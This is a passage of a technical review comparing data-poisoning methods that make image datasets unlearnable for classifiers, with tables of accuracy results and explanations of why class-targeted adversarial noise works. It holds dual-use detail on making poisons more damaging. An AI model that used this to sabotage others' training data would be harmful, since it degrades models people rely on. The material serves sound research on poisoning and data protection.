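One possible reason is that an untargeted attack spreads each class over many targets. It makes a model see some dogs as cats and others as deer, horses or frogs, and does the same with every other class. The faint cat pattern then appears on pictures with many different labels, so it predicts none of them well. Tao and colleagues designed their attacks with this kind of consistency in mind, injecting non-robust features "correlated consistently with a specific label". But they did not compare their fixed-target poison with an untargeted one, so they have no direct evidence that consistency made it work.

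The other explanation, which Fowl and colleagues propose in their main text for the ImageNet results, is that untargeted attacks can push images into a relatively small number of classes. Suppose an attack pushes images from hundreds of ImageNet classes into "sea urchin". A sea urchin pattern would then be a poor predictor of an image's label, so using it would do little to help a network fit the training data. The network would instead learn from the visible content, which it also needs to classify clean photographs.

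Fowl and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and do not show an attack matrix for ImageNet. Their appendix is consistent with the hypothesis, since a well-spread matrix is the opposite of a concentrated one. But "well spread" can also describe scatter, which the first explanation treats as the problem.

### How much the target reveals about the label

A short calculation removes the contradiction. Neither Fowl and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues make it, and it simplifies what real attacks do.

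Let $Y$ be the label of a training picture and $T$ the class that its perturbation pushes it towards. Suppose that the victim can read $T$ perfectly from the faint pattern. The mutual information between the two, measured in bits, is

$$I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T \mid Y).$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of the target, or how uncertain someone is about the target when they know nothing about the picture. $H(T \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once they know the label. The difference is the amount of information the label gives about the target, which equals the amount the target gives about the label.

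Each explanation concerns one term. When an attack concentrates on a few classes, $H(T)$ is low because the target is easy to guess. When an attack scatters each class over many targets, $H(T \mid Y)$ is high because knowing that a picture shows a dog isn't enough to tell which target the attack chose. Both reduce the information that the target gives about the label. A permutation avoids both problems and lets the target reveal the label completely, because it uses all $K$ classes equally often, so $H(T) = \log_2 K$, and the label determines the target, so $H(T \mid Y) = 0$.

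The victim minimises cross-entropy, which is also measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A classifier that gives all $K$ classes equal probability has a loss of $\log_2 K$. One that sees only the target can lower this loss by up to $I(T;Y)$, so that is the largest reduction the victim can get from learning what the targets mean.

With uniform scatter, for example, a cat pattern rules out the label "cat" and leaves the other nine equally likely. The loss falls from $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits to $\log_2 9 = 3.17$, a gain of 0.152 bits. With $K$ classes, the gain is $\log_2\big(K/(K-1)\big)$. The table adds other arrangements, all with classes of equal size.

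| Where the attack sends each class | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own fixed target (a permutation) | 3.32 bits | 6.64 bits | 9.97 bits |
| A fixed target that five classes share | 1.00 | 4.32 | 7.64 |
| A favourite target for 70% of images, any other wrong class for the rest | 1.54 | 3.78 | 6.10 |
| Any wrong class, with equal probability | 0.152 | 0.0145 | 0.0014 |
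| One class for everything, and a second class for that class's own images | 0.47 | 0.081 | 0.011 |

As the number of classes grows, a permutation carries more information about the true class, while uniform scatter carries almost none. A permutation carries about 22 times as much with ten classes and nearly 7,000 times as much with a thousand. The experiments show the same trend, from a tie on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to a gap of 35 points or more on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

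Real attack matrices should lie between these extremes. PGD changes an image in whatever direction raises the loss fastest, and for a picture of a dog that is often towards a similar class such as "cat". So the attack tends to push each class towards particular others, as in the third row, and it may push several classes towards the same one, as in the second. Those rows still contain a good deal of information. This fits the result on ImageNet, where the untargeted poison lowered the victim's accuracy by 30 points, far more than we would expect from uniform scatter. The 70 per cent is an invented figure, and the true value would have to be calculated from measured attack matrices.

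Some of the information in the middle rows may also be redundant. If an untargeted attack pushes each terrier towards one of several other terrier breeds, the target reveals that the picture shows some kind of terrier, which the victim network can already detect. With a permutation, the target identifies the exact breed, which is the hard part of the task and where an extra clue helps a network most.

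### Where the bits mislead

The number of bits measures how readily the victim model will learn to rely on the faint patterns, but not how much harm that reliance does, so a higher number doesn't always mean more damage.

In the last row with ten classes, the attack could send frogs to "truck" and every other class to "frog". The target then gives 0.47 bits of information about the true class, three times as much as under uniform scatter, but only about whether the picture is a frog. The victim can learn that a frog pattern means "not a frog" and that a truck pattern means "frog", which puts clean frogs and clean trucks at risk. It learns nothing wrong from the targets about the other eight classes, such as ships and horses, because no training picture has their patterns under a false label. The row in which five classes share each target has the same limitation. With 1,000 classes, the target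 gives 7.64 bits, but 800 classes never serve as a target.

A damaging poison therefore needs patterns that predict the labels, and it needs the pattern of every class to appear somewhere under the wrong one. Among attacks that send no class to itself, only a permutation reaches the maximum of $\log_2 K$ bits, and it covers every class as a matter of course. (Sending each class to itself would be just as informative, but the patterns would then support the right answer.)

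The calculation also treats all perturbations towards "cat" as the same signal, although PGD computes a different one for each picture. Tao and colleagues tested what happens when they really are the same, by adding a single perturbation to every picture in a class. With perturbations towards a fixed wrong class, this lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 15.70 to 9.40 per cent. With perturbations towards the correct class, accuracy fell much further, from 61.35 to 13.58 per cent. An identical pattern on every picture in a class evidently does damage of its own, whichever class it points to, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of a consistent target.

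This also differs from the mutual information that Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, which is between a network's internal features for clean pictures and its features for poisoned ones. Their estimate was 0.71 for clean data, 0.67 for random noise and 0.59 for an adversarial poison. Across nine poisoning methods and random noise, a larger drop in mutual information tended to go with a larger loss of accuracy. The estimate describes how much the poison changes the network's response to a picture, but not which class the attack pushes each original class towards, so it can't by itself explain why one arrangement of targets works better than another.

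### Why a scattered poison can still push accuracy below chance

With ten classes, scatter provides only 0.152 bits of information, but that can be enough to exclude the right answer. An untargeted poison can therefore leave a CIFAR-10 victim at 6.25 per cent accuracy.

Under uniform scatter, the cat pattern appears on about 556 of the 5,000 training pictures in each of the other classes and on no cats. A victim that always took the pattern to mean "not a cat" would score zero on clean cats, whereas random guessing would be right one time in ten. The measured accuracy of 6.25 per cent is between the two.

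On ImageNet the same rule would be just as harmful if the victim learned it, but the training data contains little evidence for it. A typical class has about 1,300 training pictures. Under uniform scatter, a given class's pattern appears on one or two pictures from each of the other 999 classes and on none of its own. A network would have to learn the rule from the absence of those one or two pictures in a single class.

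The calculation ignores another effect of the attack. To raise the loss on a cat picture, PGD also weakens the cat's own faint pattern. The victim model may learn that a weak cat pattern means "cat", in which case the normal pattern in a clean photograph counts against the right answer. This signal remains whichever classes the pictures move toward, so the figures in the table probably understate what an untargeted poison can do. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the damage comes from the added pattern and how much from the weakened one.

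### Victims that train without labels

If the class-targeted poison is stronger because of the link between target and label, it should lose its advantage when the victim learns without labels. Wang and colleagues' results test this, although they ran the experiments for another purpose. They trained networks with four contrastive methods, which learn by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then froze each network and trained a single linear layer on top, using the poisoned pictures with their labels. The table compares the clean accuracy of these networks with that of ordinary supervised training, at a budget of 8/255.

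| Training method | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, class-targeted | CIFAR-100, untargeted | CIFAR-100, class-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9.6% | 9.5% | 42.7% | 3.2% |
| SimCLR | 41.5% | 48.4% | 11.1% | 25.6% |
| MoCo | 31.5% | 53.8% | 9.8% | 26.6% |
| BYOL | 44.0% | 53.0% | 10.1% | 26.1% |
| SimSiam | 42.8% | 51.1% | 14.0% | 28.8% |

The order reverses for all four contrastive methods on both datasets, with the untargeted attack doing more damage. Without poison, these methods reach about 91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64 to 68 per cent on CIFAR-100.

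In the CIFAR-100 columns, the untargeted poison took SimCLR from 63.9 to 11.1 per cent, so its perturbations plainly changed the pictures in ways that matter to a network. The 42.7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the poison was simply a failure, like the unlucky attempts that Fowl and colleagues describe. Its perturbations seem to lack a reliable connection to the labels. SimCLR doesn't use labels, so this would weaken the poison only against a learner that does.

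Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to contrastive learners to a mismatch between the features of clean and poisoned pictures. One of their measures compares how evenly a network spreads the two sets of pictures over its feature space. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the difference was 0.77 with the untargeted poison and 0.44 with the class-targeted one. Across 16 kinds of poison, a larger difference went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.88). The untargeted attack can presumably move pictures further from where they started because it can take the steepest route, while the targeted attack must move them toward a prescribed class.

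The test is imperfect because the linear layer uses labels and could learn a false association. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy recovered when they trained this layer on clean pictures, so the networks had learned useful features and part of the harm arose in the linear layer.

Which poison protects photographs better depends on how the scraper trains. A scraper who tries all five methods and keeps the best would reach 44.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the untargeted poison and 53.8 per cent with the class-targeted one. On CIFAR-100 the untargeted poison protects less well, at 42.7 per cent against 28.8, because the scraper can get around it with supervised training.

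### Does it matter which fixed class?

The choice of permutation may matter, even though every permutation without fixed points carries the same $\log_2 K$ bits. A similar class is easier to reach within the perturbation budget, which should give a stronger and more reliable pattern. A dissimilar class might make the victim's errors more absurd, but all errors lower clean accuracy equally. A poisoner can't always give every class its easiest target, because two classes may have the same nearest neighbour and a permutation can assign it to only one of them.

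None of the comparisons described here varies only the target. The closest work concerns the other kind of poisoning, in which the attacker wants the victim model to misclassify one chosen test image. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) compares all nine possible wrong classes for individual images and reports that the choice of class markedly affects how hard the attack is. It covers 100 test images per true class, half of them among the hardest to poison and half among the easiest. Availability poisoning could show a similar effect, but averaging over thousands of images and all the classes might hide most of it.

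A poison can evidently ruin a model whether its target class is related or unrelated to the original class. Fowl and colleagues moved three places along the ImageNet list, which keeps related classes together, so the target for one breed of dog is usually another breed. Wang and colleagues moved one place along the CIFAR-100 list for their augmented poison. That list is alphabetical, so the target for apples is "aquarium fish" and the target for beds is "bee". Accuracy fell to 1.45 per cent with the ImageNet poison and 7.3 per cent with the CIFAR-100 poison, but the datasets and attacks differ too much for these numbers to show which mapping is better.

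Random targets have had even less attention. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) uses random wrong labels, but only to train a deliberately bad model. It then computes perturbations that steer the victim's parameters towards that model's. When all of CIFAR-10 was poisoned at a budget of 25/255, this method left 14.8 to 19.4 per cent accuracy, depending on what the poisoner knew, and a class-targeted adversarial poison left 8.2 per cent. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, the ranges overlapped, with 14.1 to 23.7 per cent for their method and 21.8 per cent for the class-targeted poison. Because the two methods compute their perturbations so differently, we can't use these results to separate the effect of a random target from that of a fixed one. They do show that a fixed mapping doesn't guarantee near-total damage, since Fowl and colleagues reached 1.45 per cent on the full ImageNet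 with less than a third of the budget.

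## Why did some studies find that adversarial noise barely poisons?

Shortly before Fowl and colleagues published their poisons, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) reported in *Unlearnable Examples* that adversarial noise on CIFAR-10 was almost harmless, because a network trained on the noisy images still learned to classify ordinary ones. They recommended noise that lowers the loss instead of raising it. Fowl and colleagues then compared the two on a ResNet-18 and found that adversarial noise was the stronger poison. Their untargeted version reduced clean accuracy to 6.25 per cent, compared with 19.85 per cent for the loss-lowering noise.

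*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) still repeats the older finding that adversarial examples made with 20 steps of PGD fail to mislead networks during training, and adds that 250 steps make them work. It takes the first claim from Huang and colleagues and the second from Fowl and colleagues, so its statement is not a new replication of either.

### Raising the loss and lowering it

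What Huang and colleagues call error-maximising noise is an ordinary untargeted attack. They ran 20 steps of PGD against a trained ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. Error-minimising noise comes from the same update with the sign reversed, so each step makes the true label easier to predict. They compute it against a network that is still learning. The network trains for ten steps on the perturbed images, PGD then updates the noise on every image, and the two alternate until the network gets fewer than 1 per cent of the perturbed images wrong. A victim model should then find so little loss left in these images that it has almost nothing to learn from them. (*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts (2021)* explains the success of such noise differently, as a shortcut.)

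The comparison therefore changes both the direction of the loss and whether the crafting model is fixed. The second change may matter a great deal. When Tao and colleagues lowered the loss on the true class against a fixed, trained network, the victim model kept 61.35 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.93 per cent under the alternating procedure.

Huang and colleagues also tried adversarial noise with a single perturbation for each class. The network stopped learning anything useful after about 15 passes through the data, but its accuracy had reached 50 per cent by then. They considered the noise only partly effective because a trainer could stop training when accuracy peaked. They found the network robust to separate adversarial noise for each image, but they show this result in learning curves and don't give a number.

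The two groups report nearly the same result for error-minimising noise, 19.93 and 19.85 per cent, but they disagree about adversarial noise computed separately for each image.

Huang and colleagues explained their result by arguing that noise which differs from image to image has no explicit correlation with the label, and that a network learns more from images with a high loss than from those with a low loss. The non-robust feature account gives a reason to doubt both points. Two perturbations towards "cat" can differ at every pixel and still carry the same cat pattern, which a network can then associate with a label. The loss is high on the model used to craft the noise, but the victim models that Fowl and colleagues trained easily fitted more than 99.9 per cent of the images.

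An experiment in Huang and colleagues' own appendix also suggests that networks learn adversarial noise readily. They added one perturbation per class to part of the training set, then tested whether putting a class's perturbation on clean test images of other classes made the network predict that class. With adversarial noise on 20 per cent of the training images, it did so more than 75 per cent of the time. Random and error-minimising noise had to be on at least 80 per cent of the images to reach that rate.

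### How much do the extra steps explain?

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the number of PGD steps. Fowl and colleagues tested 50, 100 and 250 steps but not 20. Other experiments help fill the gap. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a class-targeted attack with 30 steps as one part of a larger method. Nakkiran's fixed-target dataset used 10 steps. His network gave 40.4 per cent of test images the shifted label, and if the classes are renamed, that figure becomes the clean accuracy of the corresponding poison. All the attacks below use CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255.

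| Steps | Attack | Experiment | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untargeted | Fowl and colleagues | 76.35% |
| 10 | Class-targeted | Nakkiran, classes renamed | about 40% |
| 20 | Untargeted | Huang and colleagues | little damage |
| 30 | Class-targeted | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 28.59% |
| 50 | Untargeted | Fowl and colleagues | 16.53% |
| 100 | Untargeted | Fowl and colleagues | 9.87% |
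| 100 | Class-targeted | Tao and colleagues | 15.70% |
| 250 | Untargeted | Fowl and colleagues | 6.25% |

More steps make a stronger poison. Within one set-up, going from 50 to 250 steps lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, and the same trend held for all five victim architectures. But the trend doesn't explain why a 20-step poison would be almost harmless. The rows on either side of Huang and colleagues' result suggest that accuracy at 20 steps should be perhaps 30 to 40 per cent, although both rows come from class-targeted attacks. The usual explanation is that 20 steps are too few and 250 are enough. The number of steps probably does matter, but it probably doesn't account for the full size of the difference.

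The extra steps can't work by making the perturbation larger, because the one-step attack in the top row, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), already moves every colour value by the full budget. It still did far less damage than any of the longer attacks that Fowl and colleagues tested. When Huang and colleagues made error-minimising noise, they moved each value by a tenth of the budget per step. If they used the same step size for adversarial noise, 20 steps were enough to move a value from one end of its permitted range to the other.

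Nakkiran's 10-step attack fooled its crafting model almost every time, but it fooled a newly trained network only about half the time. So a failure to fool the crafting model can't explain why short attacks poison weakly either. Steps beyond the tenth could barely raise the crafting model's error rate, but they could still make other networks respond much more strongly.

### Fooling the crafting model is not enough

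Fowl and colleagues also changed what the attack optimises. The table shows clean accuracy for two victim architectures. The crafting model is a ResNet-18 throughout.

| How they made the poison | ResNet-18 victim | GoogLeNet victim |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the cross-entropy loss | 6.25% | 7.03% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 48.40% | 19.25% |
| FGSM | 76.35% | 47.50% |
| "Feature explosion" loss | 83.26% | 78.53% |
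| PGD against an adversarially trained network | 81.79% | 80.99% |

The Carlini–Wagner loss is the most instructive case, because it belongs to a well-known and effective attack. It compares the network's score for the true class with its highest score for any other class. In its usual form, the loss stops changing once the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. Cross-entropy has no such limit. If $p$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes and $e_y$ is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's scores is

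$$\nabla_z L = p - e_y.$$

Once the network gives a dog image a probability of 1 for "cat", this equals $+1$ for "cat", $-1$ for "dog" and 0 for everything else. PGD therefore keeps adding evidence for "cat" and removing evidence for "dog" long after the prediction has changed. Without its cut-off, the Carlini–Wagner loss would push in the same direction, so the cut-off probably explains the gap between 48.40 and 6.25 per cent. This is an inference, because Fowl and colleagues don't specify which form of the loss they used.

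The feature explosion attack distorts the network's internal features without aiming at any class. It did little more damage than random noise, which left a ResNet-18 with 90.52 per cent accuracy. Evidently, a perturbation can greatly change an image's internal features without causing a model trained on that image to learn anything false about the classes.

In the bottom row, the attack still runs for the full 250 steps, and only the crafting model changes, to an adversarially trained network. The poison may be weak because such a network ignores most non-robust features, or because it is hard to fool.

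Nakkiran's special attack fools the crafting model almost every time but hardly affects other networks. After the same renaming of classes, a poison made this way would leave about 76 per cent clean accuracy, compared with about 40 per cent for his ordinary PGD attack, so how well the noise poisons depends on how it affects other networks.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues effectively ran the opposite experiment, averaging the attack's gradients over several trained ResNet-18s (five by default), which favours directions that all of them respond to. The clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim fell from 28.59 to 12.77 per cent, and that of a VGG-19 from 30.56 to 16.10 per cent. We would expect this if the damage comes from features that networks share.

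### Choices that matter less

Fowl and colleagues crafted their main poisons with data augmentation, meaning that PGD computed its gradients through random changes to the image. Huang and colleagues don't mention doing this for their adversarial noise, but it seems to be a minor factor. With a different optimiser, SignAdam, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 was 6.17 per cent with augmentation and 6.96 per cent without it. On the other architectures, leaving out augmentation raised clean accuracy by at most about 1.4 points.

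The architecture of the crafting model had a larger effect, but a much smaller one than adversarial training. A ResNet-18 victim reached 9.71 per cent accuracy when trained on poisons from a ResNet-50, 10.05 per cent on those from a plain convolutional network, 12.42 per cent on those from a MobileNetV2 and 18.53 per cent on those from a VGG-19. Accuracy never exceeded 24 per cent across all 25 pairings of crafting and victim architecture.

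Matching the victim's architecture isn't necessary either. A VGG-19 reached 20.88 per cent accuracy when trained on poisons from another VGG-19, but only 10.98 per cent when trained on poisons from a ResNet-18. Some networks are apparently better sources of transferable patterns than others, and the ResNet-18, which both groups used, was the best of the five against every victim.

### Where adversarial poisons rank now

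Fowl and colleagues reported that their poison worked much better than the methods available in 2021. Besides error-minimising noise, they compared it with a trained perturbation generator, which left accuracy at 31.10 per cent, an attack that aligns training gradients with a harmful objective (53.67) and one that makes gradients vanish (84.24). In the face recognition test, the class-targeted version cut accuracy on the protected people to 8 per cent, compared with the 16 per cent that Huang and colleagues had reported.

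Later comparisons are less favourable to adversarial noise. The table shows the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in two studies from 2026. The middle columns show Liu and colleagues' results for victims trained with and without the usual random crops and horizontal flips.

| Poison | Liu and colleagues, no crops or flips | Liu and colleagues, crops and flips | Wang, Zhang and colleagues |
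|---|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted adversarial | 35.90% | 19.11% | 31.41% |
| Error-minimising | 21.43% | 24.82% | 18.26% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 28.43% | 8.94% | 9.42% |
| Autoregressive noise | 16.89% | 17.57% | 11.68% |
| Perturbation-induced linearization | 14.70% | 12.87% | – |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found the class-targeted poison the weakest of 13 methods on a ResNet-18, though two others were weaker on a VGG-19. Liu and colleagues ranked it fourth of nine, ahead of error-minimising noise, when the victim trained with routine crops and flips, but eighth, behind that noise, when the victim trained without them. This may be because a network trained without crops and flips can memorise individual pictures and depends less on patterns that recur across a class, but neither study tested this.

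Self-ensemble protection, the strongest method in two of the three columns, computes its perturbations against several checkpoints from one network's training. Its success is further evidence that perturbations computed against a single network do less damage than they could. Perturbation-induced linearization, Liu and colleagues' own method, needs only a linear classifier. Perturbing CIFAR-10 with it took 41 seconds, compared with under half an hour for error-minimising noise and about 11 hours for the class-targeted poison.

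The number of classes also affects the ranking. On CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy to 14.81 per cent with separate noise for each image and 3.95 per cent with one perturbation per class. On the same dataset, Wang, Zhu and Gao measured 42.7 per cent with the untargeted adversarial poison and 3.2 per cent with the class-targeted one. In these results, adversarial noise is a much weaker poison than error-minimising noise if the attack is untargeted, but slightly stronger if it has a fixed target.

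All these rankings are for a victim that trains every layer from scratch. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, gave the victim a pretrained ResNet-18 and froze its first two blocks. Accuracy after training on error-minimising noise rose from 18.47 to 64.93 per cent, and on autoregressive noise from 13.91 to 79.27 per cent, so autoregressive noise went from being the stronger poison to the weaker one. Their frozen-layer comparison does not include class-targeted poisons.

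### What remains unexplained

The original studies both used an untargeted attack, the same budget and a ResNet-18 as the crafting model, so none of these explains their conflicting results. Random crops and flips don't explain the conflict either, because Huang and colleagues' victim models already trained with them. The number of attack steps has a measured effect, but it is probably too small to make a devastating poison harmless.

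The other possible explanations are conjecture. Untargeted poisons vary in strength from one attempt to the next, and Fowl and colleagues report one of their better ones, so Huang and colleagues may have tested a weak one. Fowl and colleagues also appear to have run PGD from several random starts per image, since they mention using only one as a way to save time. Neither group measured the effect of these restarts.

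Results also differ between studies of nominally the same poison. For the class-targeted attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues reported a test accuracy of 7.25 per cent; Wang, Zhu and Gao reported 9.5; Liu and colleagues reported 19.11 with crops and flips; and Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported 31.41, with a standard deviation of 5.41 points over three runs. The 24-point spread is wider than the gap between class-targeted and error-minimising noise in any column of the table of 2026 results.

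## Are the injected signals class features or merely shortcuts?

Error-minimising noise makes the true label easier to predict, rather than pushing a dog towards "cat", yet models trained on it still classify clean images poorly. The random class patterns that Tao and colleagues made without a crafting model have the same effect. These results suggest a simpler explanation for all availability poisons: the perturbations work because a model can easily predict the label from them, whatever they depict.

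Yu, Zhang and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. They argue that a network that can predict the label from the code gains little by learning what dogs look like, so it does badly on ordinary photographs, which don't contain the code.

### Reading labels from the noise alone

To test this, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone, giving each the label of its image. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. It fitted only 49.9 per cent of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, but 100 per cent of the perturbations from a class-targeted attack, 91.5 per cent of those from an untargeted attack, and 100 per cent of the error-minimising noise. The results hardly changed when they replaced the crafting model's piecewise-linear activation functions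 with smooth ones, so those functions were not the cause.

The 91.5 per cent is higher than one might expect, since an untargeted attack can push dog images towards several different classes. The result is probably this high because the attack also weakens the faint dog pattern in each image, and a linear classifier can learn to predict the label from that weakening.

### Noise that depicts nothing

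Yu and colleagues then built perturbations without using any photographs. They randomly assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew a separate point near that corner for every picture in the class. They turned each point into an image by copying each coordinate into an 8 × 8 block of pixels, then reduced the image's intensity until it was hard to see. Perturbing all of CIFAR-10 this way took under three seconds, compared with more than an hour for adversarial examples on the same machine.

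A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting data had a clean accuracy of 13.54 per cent. On CIFAR-100 it reached 9.0 per cent, well above the 1 per cent expected from guessing but far below the 74.8 per cent it reached when trained on clean data. Evidently, a poison can work without features of any real class.

Linear separability (the property that a linear classifier can tell the classes apart) is not sufficient for a poison to work, although Yu and colleagues concluded that it is. In their own control, they skipped the copying step and gave every pixel its own coordinate. The points were still easy to separate, but victim models trained with random crops and flips kept a high clean accuracy. A crop shifts the picture by a few pixels, which scrambles fine-grained noise but leaves most of an 8 × 8 block in place. For a poison to work, the victim must be able to learn the code as it appears during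 training, after any crops and flips.

### Why a linear fit suits both explanations

The linear test establishes that adversarial perturbations could serve as a code. It can't establish that they are only a code, as a small example shows. Take two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and a linear crafting model that classifies an image $x$ by the sign of $w^\top x$. The strongest attack within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ adds

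$$\delta = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sgn}(w)$$

to an image of class $y$. Every image of one class gets the same perturbation, and every image of the other class gets its negative, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly. But $w$ comes from training on real photographs, and $\mathrm{sgn}(w)$ is the very pattern that distinguishes the classes in clean images. If we replaced it with a random pattern of pluses and minuses, the perturbations would be just as separable and would have nothing to do with either class.

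So the non-robust feature account also predicts a good linear fit. To decide between the accounts, we need cases where they predict different things.

### Poisons and victims that don't fit the linear story

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, repeated the linear test on more poisons and found a counterexample in autoregressive noise, which uses a fixed rule to compute each pixel value from its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58 per cent of these perturbations, compared with 53.88 per cent of clean images, yet the noise cut a ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 13.77 per cent. Linear separability is therefore not necessary either. The noise is still simple enough for a small convolutional network to classify, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest simplicity as the better criterion.

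The victim also trains on perturbations only as part of images. Zhu and colleagues ran the linear test on both the poisoned images and the noise, and trained victim networks of different depths. In the table, the middle columns give the share of training examples that a linear classifier fits, and the last two give clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The three-layer network is fully connected.

| Poison | Linear fit, noise alone | Linear fit, poisoned images | Three-layer victim | ResNet-18 victim |
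|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.99% | 62.12% | 94.45% |
| Error-minimising | 99.32% | 99.37% | 28.54% | 24.17% |
| Adversarial | 86.53% | 56.96% | 61.03% | 11.21% |
| Autoregressive | 42.09% | 48.13% | 62.02% | 17.41% |

Error-minimising noise behaves as the linear version of the shortcut account predicts. A linear classifier predicts the label almost perfectly even when the noise is added to the images, and both shallow and deep networks trained on the poisoned data fail. With the adversarial poison, by contrast, a linear classifier trained on the poisoned images does only nine points better than on clean data, and the three-layer network loses about one point of accuracy. Yet this poison harms the ResNet-18 far more than error-minimising noise does.

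Yu and colleagues found that a two-layer network could fit essentially all adversarial perturbations when trained on them alone. But when Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the poisoned photographs, its clean accuracy was 55.78 per cent, against 56.15 per cent without poison. The network apparently didn't learn the perturbations once they were mixed with photographs, even though it could fit them in isolation. The poison affects deep convolutional networks like the crafting model much more than simple networks. That is easier to explain if the perturbations carry patterns that deep convolutional networks use to classify photographs.

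*Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) makes the opposite prediction for poisons in general, that the more separable the noise is, the more a victim model will rely on it instead of the image. Across nine poisons, Zhu and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between damage and the separability of the noise (0.03), and a weak one between damage and the separability of the poisoned images (0.28). The 0.03 is weaker evidence against the prediction than it looks, because seven of the nine kinds of noise scored above 92 per cent for separability, and the order of such close scores is mostly chance.

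### What a poisoned network still knows

A network that relied on a meaningless code should have learned little about photographs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by freezing the victim model, discarding its last layer and training a new one on 5,000 clean images. The new layer can only reweight features the victim already computes, so a high score means those features are useful for clean photographs. They repeated the test on the victim after each training epoch and reported the best result.

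| What the frozen network trained on | Best clean accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random parameters) | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising noise, separate for each image | 39.56% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| One random pattern per class | 66.79% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 69.99% |

Random patterns give a score of 66.79 per cent even though they contain no class features, which seems to conflict with this reading. This is because, with random patterns and autoregressive noise, the network learned useful features in the first few passes, and these then deteriorated as it came to rely on the noise. With the adversarial poison, the useful features kept improving throughout training, while the network's own accuracy on clean images fell below chance. By the end, its features could classify nearly 70 per cent of clean photographs, but its last layer attached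 them to the wrong classes.

We can't tell from this experiment whether those features respond to the faint patterns or to the visible animals, because both were in the training pictures. The method is also not a practical way to get around the poison, because clean data alone can work well. In the mixing experiments by Yu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on only a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, reached 82.6 per cent.

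### The test that separates the accounts

Relabelling distinguishes the two accounts more directly. If the perturbations contain real features of another class, changing the labels to that class should restore clean accuracy. If they are an arbitrary code, clean accuracy should stay low, because the new label is just another name for the code and no longer matches the dog visible in the image.

When adversarial poisons are relabelled with the classes their perturbations point to, networks trained on them can usually classify clean images. This suggests that the perturbations mostly contain real class features. Relabelling Fowl and colleagues' untargeted poison recovered most of the lost accuracy, and networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-target images scored well above chance. Relabelling failed with Nakkiran's perturbations, which were built to avoid shared features, so it doesn't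 work for every adversarial perturbation.

No comparable experiment seems to exist for synthetic, autoregressive or error-minimising noise. Synthetic and autoregressive noise isn't aimed at any class, so there is no obvious new label to try. A fair test would assign the labels some other way and check that no assignment helps. With error-minimising noise, the crafting model already gives the poisoned picture its correct label, so relabelling by its predictions would change almost nothing.

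Liu and colleagues ran a related test that covers some of these poisons. They moved perturbations from one training picture to another at random and checked whether a victim model predicted the class the perturbation came from. It did so 99.52 per cent of the time for autoregressive noise and 94.10 per cent for Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, so for these two poisons the prediction depends on the code, whatever the picture shows. The figure was only 17.71 per cent for a variant of error-minimising noise designed to survive adversarial training, although that noise is also an effective poison. Some perturbations seem to depend on the picture they were made for, which doesn't fit the idea of a code that works on any picture.

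### Lost information

Several newer theories try to explain all these poisons at once. In one of them, Zhu and colleagues propose that a poison works by reducing the mutual information $I(Z;Z')$ between the features $Z$ that a network computes for a clean picture and the features $Z'$ that it computes for the poisoned version. If $I(Z;Z')$ is high, what the network learns from poisoned pictures should carry over to clean ones.

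Their main theorem suggests a way to lower it. If the poisoned features of each class $Y$ roughly follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma_Y$, then $I(Z;Z')$ has an upper limit that contains the term

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_Y \log \det \Sigma_Y.$$

The determinant is small when a class's features are packed closely together, so a poisoner can lower the limit by giving all the dog images similar features. The limit also contains $H(Z' \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the poisoned features that remains once the clean ones are known. Zhu and colleagues treat this term as constant because the poisoning method and the training routine are fixed. That is reasonable for designing a poison, but the term can differ between methods, so the theorem can't be used to rank existing poisons.

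The evidence for mutual information is better than for linear separability. The rank correlation between lost information and lost accuracy was 0.78. When Zhu and colleagues added to the adversarial attack a term that lowers mutual information, estimated mutual information fell from 0.587 to 0.518 and clean accuracy fell from 11.21 to 10.01 per cent. A poison designed around the theorem left accuracy at 9.95 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1.17 per cent on CIFAR-100, both close to chance.

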